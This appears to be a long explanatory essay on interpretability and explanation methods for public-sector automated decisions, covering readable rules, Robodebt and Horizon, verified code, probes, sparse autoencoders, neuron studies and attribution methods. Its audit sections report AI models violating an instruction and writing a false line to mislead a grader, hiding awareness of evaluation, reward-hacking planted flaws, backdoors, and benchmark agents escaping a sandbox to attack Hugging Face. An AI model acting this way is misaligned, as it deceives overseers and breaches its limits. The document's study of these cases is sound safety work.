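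Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS and warns of typing errors. If staff get 1 per cent of 130 answers wrong, about 73 per cent of questionnaires contain a mistake. But in 2018, after two other researchers matched the COMPAS score with a simple formula, the company behind it, Equivant, said that the risk score has only six inputs and that the other questions assess what help a person needs. With six inputs, about 6 per cent of questionnaires would contain a mistake in at least one of them.

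The most important reply is that a readable rule can still be a bad one, which is true of any written rule, including the agency's old one. Both methods were wrong about one person in three. Both also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues connect this with age and with black defendants' longer criminal records in the data (4.4 crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants). They say people can argue about their list's fairness more easily, but they do not claim that it is fair.

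A benefits agency also worries that claimants who know its rules will get round them. Rudin answers that if people can game a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. Her argument holds for credit scores, where paying off debts improves the score and also makes someone a better borrower. It is weaker for the agency, because anyone who knows that reviews start at a gap of 20 per cent can hide 19 per cent without being reviewed. Random checks would help, and the agency would need some anyway to learn what its rules miss.

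Rudin proposes that the law forbid an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an unreadable model to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. The weaker version seems hard to object to for a system like the agency's. It would take analysts some time, but if the unreadable model is better, the report would show by how much.

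### Why this works for tables but not for text and images

Rudin argues that these ties occur because limited data usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a simple model.

For example, the agency's lists with and without the final rule disagree about only 20 claims, and the longer list is right about 14 of them. Tossing a coin for each claim would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, so the data are only weak evidence that either list is better, and the agency might as well use the shorter one. Rudin presents the general argument as a theory, and it does not guarantee that a readable model exists for every table, so an agency has to look for one.

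For images, the argument fails at an earlier step, because simple methods do far worse than deep neural networks and so are not in the set of nearly equal models. A model receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. No single pixel means anything by itself, so a short rule about a few of them would be readable but useless. The same problem arises with text, where the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

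For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can check which parts the network matched, but the network learned its measure of similarity in training, and that measure is no easier to read than the original networks were.

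### Robodebt and Horizon

Two public scandals involved no learned model. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to reclaim benefits. It compared people's yearly income in tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. If they did not supply payslips, the software often spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

A person might have no income for 13 fortnights, receive benefits, and then work for the other 13 fortnights of the year at 2,000 dollars a fortnight. Their yearly income is 26,000 dollars, or 1,000 per fortnight on average. The software would treat them as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits and declared none of it.

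Anyone who has done seasonal work could see the mistake. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. A tribunal member ruled in several cases in 2017 that an average could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. It conceded only after a court case in 2019, and in 2020 it promised to repay about 720 million dollars. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

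In Britain, the software itself was at fault. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and prosecutors relied on its figures to convict more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. Fujitsu's engineers could read the code and kept a log of known errors. The defendants had access to neither, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly without evidence to the contrary. The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was reliable. In December 2019, the High Court found that Horizon's errors could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

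Rudin claims only that readable rules make errors easier to find, and neither case refutes this. In Robodebt, lawyers could see what was wrong with using an average without access to the code, but the people who found the error had no power to stop the scheme. With Horizon, the people who needed to read the system could not, and a law requiring conventional code would not have helped them.

### Learned models that people can read

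For tasks that simple rules cannot do, some researchers try to make the learned model itself readable. An early attempt, *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), turned small trained networks into ordinary Python programs. The software trained the smallest network that could do a task perfectly, simplified its weights and looked for patterns in its activations. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the activations fell into four tight clusters. The software represented these as two yes-or-no values, the digit to write down and the digit to carry, and then searched for the shortest formula connecting them. It solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 Turbo failed when asked to write programs from examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 in total. The method depends on tasks having exact answers and activations forming tidy clusters,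 and both are rare with everyday language.

Researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each part of the model then connects to few others, so a researcher can trace how the model performs a simple task. The set of parts that performs a task, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal quality. One model needed nine connections to close quoted text with the right quotation mark. One neuron detected the opening mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the quoted text.

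Another circuit counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and a test confirmed this. Long lists also caused the error in ordinary models of similar ability. A government would want this kind of understanding because it revealed a failure before anyone had encountered it in use.

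Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, in training and in use, than ordinary models of the same ability, and they do not expect the method to produce a leading model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists scaling these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an open problem. Most of the nonzero weights also lack a simple description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights one at a time, had a language model describe when each one mattered, and tested the description on new text. They found reliable descriptions for about 15 and 10 per cent of nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5 per cent or less in two ordinary ones.

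Limiting how many neurons are active at once takes less computation. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer respond at a time. A language model then described each sampled neuron and used the description to predict when that neuron would respond to new text. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model of equal quality and 50 per cent for guessing. However, the sparse model is small and can write only simple stories.

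The largest attempt at such a system is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion weights built by the company Guide Labs and described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Just before the model produces text, its computation passes through a layer of concepts that people can name, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. Each concept adds a known amount to the score of each possible word, and an operator can turn a concept up or down. The model scored within about 10 per cent of the average for models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power. In the company's experiments, the penalty for this design stayed constant as models grew.

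An online forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable even if the concepts do not drive its decisions. The design partly addresses this because the amounts add up to the output. But a label may not describe everything its concept carries, and part of the output bypasses the named concepts. The network that decides which concepts apply is also an ordinary large one, so if the agency used such a model to sort letters, it might learn that "complaint" had strongly influenced a decision, but not how the model had recognised a complaint.

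### Conventional code written by AI, with proof

The other route avoids the learned model in the finished system. An AI system writes conventional code together with a proof that the code meets a specification, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker tests every step. Nobody has to trust the AI or read the proof. (Proofs about a neural network's own weights are a separate problem.)

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of specifications, mostly for single functions. The models wrote code and proved that it met the specification for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. By the following spring, De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*, a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that any data under a gigabyte can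 be compressed and decompressed to give exactly the original. According to the blog post *log who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents did this autonomously. Later testing, with 105 million runs, found two bugs in the program. Bowne and Spindler (2026) note in *Formally Verified Code* that both were outside the proved code.

Larger programs are harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write 43 whole collections of connected code and prove them correct. The best agent completed 27 but proved none of the specifications in the hardest collection.

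AI can also help verify older software, which may matter more to governments with old systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The work took 102 days and 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, and they found 11 bugs. They planned the work in detail themselves. Their theorem covers what the system may output, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will output anything or that one program's data can't leak to another.

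All these results depend on the specification being right. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. In tests reported in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), 6 per cent of all attempts on one set of tasks and 3 per cent on another likewise passed every proof but failed hidden tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that passed its proof even though an AI agent had mixed up the derivation of cryptographic keys. *claimcheck* offers a tool as a partial remedy. A language model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the original request, so that any difference between the two shows up. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) concludes that specifications are "where human attention now belongs".

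A useful specification for Horizon would have been easy to write. It would have required a branch's balance to equal its opening balance plus everything paid in minus everything paid out, and it would have barred anyone from changing an entry without leaving a record. A proof that the software met this specification could have kept many people out of prison. But a proof would not have helped against Robodebt, because its software averaged incomes exactly as officials intended. The government could have had that software verified and advertised it as such.

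The method also works only where somebody can state precisely what the software should do. The agency can specify how to calculate a payment and have AI write the code and prove it correct, but it cannot specify what makes a photograph show a damp wall or a letter describe an eviction. If unreadable models were banned, it would have to pay staff to make those judgments. A less drastic rule would let a learned model copy figures from a scanned payslip, show them to the claimant for correction, and leave the decision to a readable list of rules. The model could still misread the payslip, but the claimant could see the mistake without knowing anything about the model's weights.

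## How much of a large language model can researchers read?

A claimant can correct a misread payslip by comparing the figures, but a misread letter is harder to catch. Suppose the housing agency asks people to explain their circumstances in a letter, and an open-weight language model reads each letter and marks the claim "review" or "pass". The agency has the weights and can record every activation. If a claimant asks what in her letter led to the review, somebody has to turn those numbers into an explanation an official can use. Researchers have several methods for this, but each recovers only part of what the model computes.

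A language model splits the letter into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers. The lists pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and thousands of neurons also add to the lists. A neuron is a small formula like *a* or *b* in the agency's nine-number model. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token. Most interpretability methods read the lists partway through, after the model has combined the words into something more abstract but before it produces an output.

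### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Officials might label some old letters by whether they mention an eviction, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. If there were only three activations per letter, the eviction letters might average (4, 1, 2) and the others (1, 1, 3). The difference, (3, 0, −1), is the probe. To classify a new letter, officials multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the probe and add the results. The average eviction letter scores 10 and the average other letter scores 0, so they could set the threshold at 5. A new letter with activations of (3, 5, 2) scores 7, which suggests that it mentions an eviction.

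A probe can find only what someone has thought to label. It also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it when it marks the claim. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add the probe's numbers to the activations or subtract them while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether the output changes.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that nobody has labelled. They developed them because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons.

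A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. Its first half turns a list of activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the original list by adding up a fixed pattern for each active feature, in proportion to that feature's strength. Training looks for the lowest value of

squared difference between original and rebuilt activations + penalty × total strength of the features

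The penalty favours a description with few features, much as the penalty in CORELS favours a list with few rules. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and gives the feature a label. A letter to the agency might activate "rent arrears" at strength 4 and "formal complaint" at strength 2.

Features of this kind helped explain an odd failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, slightly below chance. They found that features that respond to harm interacted with a feature linked to refusals, which kept the attention heads from picking up the correct answer. Turning down that one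 refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, but this kind of evidence is convincing because it shows that altering the proposed mechanism changes the model's behaviour.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had less success with sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 it reported testing whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request that were missing from the training examples. They did worse than ordinary probes, which also need much less computing power, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The test favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for steering, from a benchmark in which rewording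 the prompt or training the model further often worked better than interpretability methods.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features shows which concepts are active but not how one leads to another. An attribution graph is meant to show this for a single output. Researchers run one prompt and record the active features in every layer. For each pair of features, they estimate how much the earlier one raised or lowered the later one, using gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change another. They discard the weak links, leaving a diagram that leads from the words of the prompt to the output. They then suppress some of the features in the real model to check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

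In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used the method to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model started the second line. The model was evidently planning ahead, although it produces text one token at a time.

The same researchers said at the time that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph covered only part of the model's computation on one prompt. If the agency had 40 disputed letters and the same success rate, it could expect a useful account of about ten of them.

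### Single neurons

Researchers would not need sparse autoencoders if they could read the neurons themselves. They can do so in the agency's nine-number model, where *b* is the brake for claimants with several employers. For language models, this long seemed hopeless. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that in 2023 a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

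Several studies in 2026 were much more optimistic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders did, so researchers could trace circuits through the neurons directly.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations for each input, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

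They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another language model, given only the description, could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted values predicted from its description, they undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage, counting only the places where the neuron fires strongly. The comparison with random text makes the 95 per cent figure look better than it is, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah.

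Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the computation as well as what activates them. One neuron in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually meant changing many neurons, most of which were related to the fact.

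Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the Jacobian lens, which uses averages over many texts to estimate which words a pattern of activations makes more likely. Its readings can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe an improved version that sorts the activations into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings.

Cammarata, who also worked on the Tigges study, makes the boldest claim. He thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that networks were never as tangled as they seemed. In preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these outputs have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He says the shares depend on what counts as one job and how many weak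 activations researchers include. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the answer.

Other researchers were not convinced. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings. Cammarata himself accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

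The two estimates probably describe different things, which would explain why they seem to conflict. A clerk could have correct descriptions of both neurons in the nine-number model and still not know that it flags people with exactly three employers at a gap of 8 per cent, because working that out requires combining *a*, *b* and the threshold. The clerk can do that arithmetic for two neurons, but a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and a behaviour may depend on hundreds of neurons at once. Good descriptions of single neurons are progress, but they are still far from an account of what the model will do.

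### Natural language autoencoders

The methods described so far produce numbers, labels or diagrams that a specialist has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, trained at Anthropic, that describes activations in ordinary prose.

The system has two modules, and both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and it writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the model's layers up to the point where the activations came from. It receives the text without the activations and tries to rebuild them. Training minimises the average of

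‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

where *h* is the original list of activations, *V*(*h*) is the verbalizer's text and *R*(*V*(*h*)) is the list that the reconstructor makes from it. The double bars and the square mean that the error is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial, writing several descriptions of the same activations and receiving a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

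This formula does not require the text to make sense to a person, so the researchers first trained both modules on another language model's summaries of ordinary texts, and later penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. They also checked whether the two modules had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

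The finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means reconstructing the activations perfectly. Their reconstructions therefore left out 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. However, they could test this only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. There is no comparable record for checking claims about what the model has inferred or intends.

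Researchers can get round this by editing a description and checking whether the model's output changes. The researchers returned to the rhyming couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This succeeded about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The description had therefore captured something the model used, but not precisely enough for reliable control.

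### What audits have found

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and they suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreigner writing in English. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found questions that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

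In another case, the researchers rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

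More worryingly, an audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found that it had used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, after being told not to, and had added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it, but the model's visible text mentioned none of this. The descriptions also showed signs that the models were aware of being evaluated but did not say so, which is a problem for any test of behaviour.

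These cases show that the tools can point investigators to a cause, which the investigators can then confirm by other means. Nobody knows what else there was to find, so the cases cannot be used to measure how often the tools miss something. To measure that, researchers train models to have known flaws. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring that developers use during training, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it did not belong. Three of four teams of human auditors identified the flaw, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

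Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of the same task to AI agents. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause of the model's planted flaw more often than agents with other tools. Some succeeded without seeing the training data that caused it, which matters to an agency because suppliers rarely hand over such data. But the benchmark covers only one model with one flaw.

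Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on a wider range of flawed models, including some with backdoors. Comparing each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

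The researchers also examined models whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the removal methods seemed only to hide the knowledge. If a model fails a test of some knowledge after such treatment, its supplier might tell the agency, in good faith but wrongly, that the knowledge is gone.

### Why two leading teams changed their aims

The investigators of the most serious AI incident of 2026 apparently did not use interpretability tools. In July, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site but could not query the main model involved. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and METR found signs of tampering in roughly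 7 per cent of those it evaluated (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report.

Seven months earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had described part of the problem in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that most techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. They said that over the previous year they had moved away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards problems they could solve directly. According to a summary of the work, researchers should choose a measurable task, start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and design something new only when those fail.

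Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had said that summer that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", in remarks reproduced in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. He did not see a realistic way for interpretability to give the robust guarantees that some people want from it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised the more modest goal as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

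Anthropic's team described a similar move on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now mostly does work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that somebody has to investigate misbehaviour by models, which has included cyberattacks on real people and systems. DeepMind's team had lost confidence in the old goal, whereas Lindsey mainly argues that the new work has become urgent.

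The older goal still has defenders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that better interpretability could make developers much better at setting bounds on a model's possible errors. He pointed out that opacity keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability research to prove its practical value, but they argue that without it nobody can fully establish what a model's goals are.

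Another argument is that important discoveries are hard to plan. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes basic research on neural networks as slow work that may bring benefits nobody can specify in advance, which makes it hard to defend when people want quick safety results.

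The neuron studies give this argument some support, since researchers returned to an idea that most of the field had abandoned and found it more useful than expected. But none of the November results comes close to what the field's founders hoped for. They hoped to anticipate problems that nobody had yet seen, perhaps even in models that did not yet exist, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

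An agency that already uses a model to read letters gains more from the narrower research, because it needs tools that work on that model now. Governments as a whole have a stronger case for funding the fuller aim. They will be buying AI systems for decades, and companies under pressure to release products have less reason to fund work whose benefits are so distant.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

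Suppose an audit of the agency's language model suggests that it tends to mark letters "review" if they contain mistakes typical of Polish speakers. Officials can take 200 such letters, correct the mistakes and run them through the model again. If many change from "review" to "pass", the agency has found a mechanism and has good grounds to withdraw the model or have it repaired, even if it doesn't understand the rest of the model.

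Showing that the model contains no such rule is much harder. The agency managed something similar for small income gaps in its nine-number model, but only with algebra that used every weight. No interpretability method can do the same for a large language model.

One difficulty is that some of the model always remains unread. If 2 to 4 per cent of a million neurons have no known function, that is 20,000 to 40,000 neurons. A harmful rule might need only a few of them, or none, because it could also arise from a combination of neurons that each look harmless. The nine-number model's treatment of people with three employers arises this way.

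Average results can also hide a rare behaviour. Switching off weak activations barely changed the prediction error of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, but removing a rule that affects one letter in 10,000 would barely change it either. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the activations that reveal it may appear only when the text contains the trigger, which an auditor does not know. If the supplier has adapted a public model and the original does not contain the flaw, an auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the weights with the earlier version, as Shone and Dunlap did.

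The agency can calculate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model is harmful. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models like the one it wants to use, 100 contain a rule that harms some group of claimants. An audit that finds such a rule 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm would catch 60 of them and miss 40. Of the 940 models that passed, 40 would be harmful, or about 4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the audit. If the audit found only 20 per cent of the rules, 80 of the 980 models that passed would be harmful, or about 8 per cent.

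To use this calculation, the agency would have to know how often the audit succeeds. Researchers can measure that only with known flaws, most of which they planted, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. A supplier who reports that an interpretability audit found nothing should also report how many planted flaws the same audit found, and in which models.

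Current methods can sometimes find the mechanism the agency needs to answer the claimant who asks about her letter. But to approve the model for every letter it will ever receive, the agency must be confident that the model has no rule that would, for example, treat people worse because of their ethnic origin. Interpretability can give the agency reasons to reject a model, but not enough reason to trust one with decisions that nobody checks.

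Orgad and colleagues point out that most methods of searching for a mechanism require a model's weights and activations, which the companies that make the most capable models usually keep private. The agency can examine its open-weight model itself or hire someone to do it. If it rented a commercial model instead, it would have to ask the supplier to do the examination.

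## Do explanations of single decisions give the true reasons?

An agency that rents a model and cannot inspect its weights can still get an explanation of each decision. Many methods need only black-box access, because they vary the inputs and record how the output changes. An official can also ask a language model to explain its decision. Claimants and reviewers are much more likely to see these kinds of explanations than a diagram of the model's internal circuits.

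### Dividing the credit

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. A widely used method, SHAP, relies on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

Suppose the housing agency has a system that flags a claim only if the income does not match the tax record and the address is new. The output is 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. The Shapley value of input *i*, out of *n* inputs, is

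φ(*i*) = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is any group of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |*S*| is its size. The output *v*(*S*) is what the system produces when the inputs in *S* have the claimant's real values and the rest have ordinary ones, in this case a matching income and an old address. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* when all the inputs are added one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the change in output when input *i* is added to *S*.

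Two inputs can be added in two orders. Adding the income mismatch first leaves the output at 0, because the address is still old. Adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1. The income mismatch's value is the average of these two changes, ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and the new address also gets ½.

The agency could truthfully tell the claimant that both facts contributed equally. But the numbers would be the same if either problem alone were enough for the system to flag a claim. The mismatch would then raise the output if it were added first and change nothing if it were added second, so its average contribution would again be ½.

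A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have led to a different result, as in the letter the CJEU suggested in the Austrian credit case. This kind of explanation distinguishes the two systems.

| The system flags a claim if | Credit for mismatch and new address | What would have prevented the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Both problems are present | ½ and ½ | A matching income, or an old address |
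| Either problem is present | ½ and ½ | A matching income and an old address together |

The credit also depends on what counts as ordinary, which for SHAP is normally an average over past cases. Suppose 20 per cent of past claims had a mismatch and 10 per cent had a new address, independently of each other. In the first system, the mismatch would then get a credit of 0.44 and the new address 0.54. The rule treats the two facts identically, and the address gets more credit only because new addresses are rarer.

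A counterfactual explanation can hide the real problem, because the agency chooses which change to mention. Suppose a system flagged income mismatches only for people with foreign-sounding names. The agency could truthfully tell a claimant that they would not have been reviewed if their income had matched, and leave out the name. An attribution would have given the name half the weight in the decision. An agency that wanted to be open would provide both kinds of explanation, though neither would tell the claimant why the rule exists.

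### What attributions cannot guarantee

The problem with the two identical attributions is general. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods with two properties. First, the credits add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of reference cases. Second, if the inputs affect the output separately, each gets the same credit as it would if it were the only input. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

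Suppose an official wants to know whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. The official could use any rule for deciding this from the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the model for which that chance is lowest. The attribution guarantees nothing better than a coin toss, which gives ½ for both. The proof works because the credits also depend on how the model treats reference cases far from the claimant's. Adjusting the model there can give it any attribution without changing how it treats people like the claimant.

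The agency's nine-number model shows how this can mislead an official. A claimant with an 8 per cent gap and three employers scores 0.5, while a reference case with the same gap and one employer scores −0.5. The explanation attributes the whole difference to the number of employers. A fourth employer would lower the claimant's score to −0.1, but an official reading the explanation might naturally conclude that more employers make a claim more suspicious.

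The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often attributions are wrong in practice. They are right for linear models, and a trained network might be simpler than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. In almost all the tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. On data in tables, simpler methods that examine only small changes around a case sometimes did much better, but on images every method was close to chance.

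They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model repeatedly. In their example, about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90 per cent of cases where a small change in ten inputs noticeably affects the output, without false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how sharply the output can change. For one input, their formula gives only five queries, so the agency can easily check a single suspicion but not every combination of inputs.

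*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) takes another approach, which is to credit groups of inputs. It proves that crediting inputs one at a time fails even for some very simple functions, but that crediting groups can work. An explanation of the agency's first system would then credit the mismatch and the new address as a pair, which is closer to the rule.

A dishonest supplier could also make the attributions look innocent. Methods such as SHAP query the model with artificial cases, often made by mixing values from different people. Researchers have built models that recognise such cases and give harmless answers to them, but apply a discriminatory rule to real people. SHAP then attributes the model's decisions about real people to harmless inputs. The agency could still discover the discrimination by comparing how often the model flags real claims from different groups.

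### Whether a language model's reasons are its own

The language model that reads claimants' letters could add a sentence explaining each "review" or "pass" decision. To test whether such explanations give the true reasons, researchers change something in the input and check whether the decision changes and whether the change appears in the explanation.

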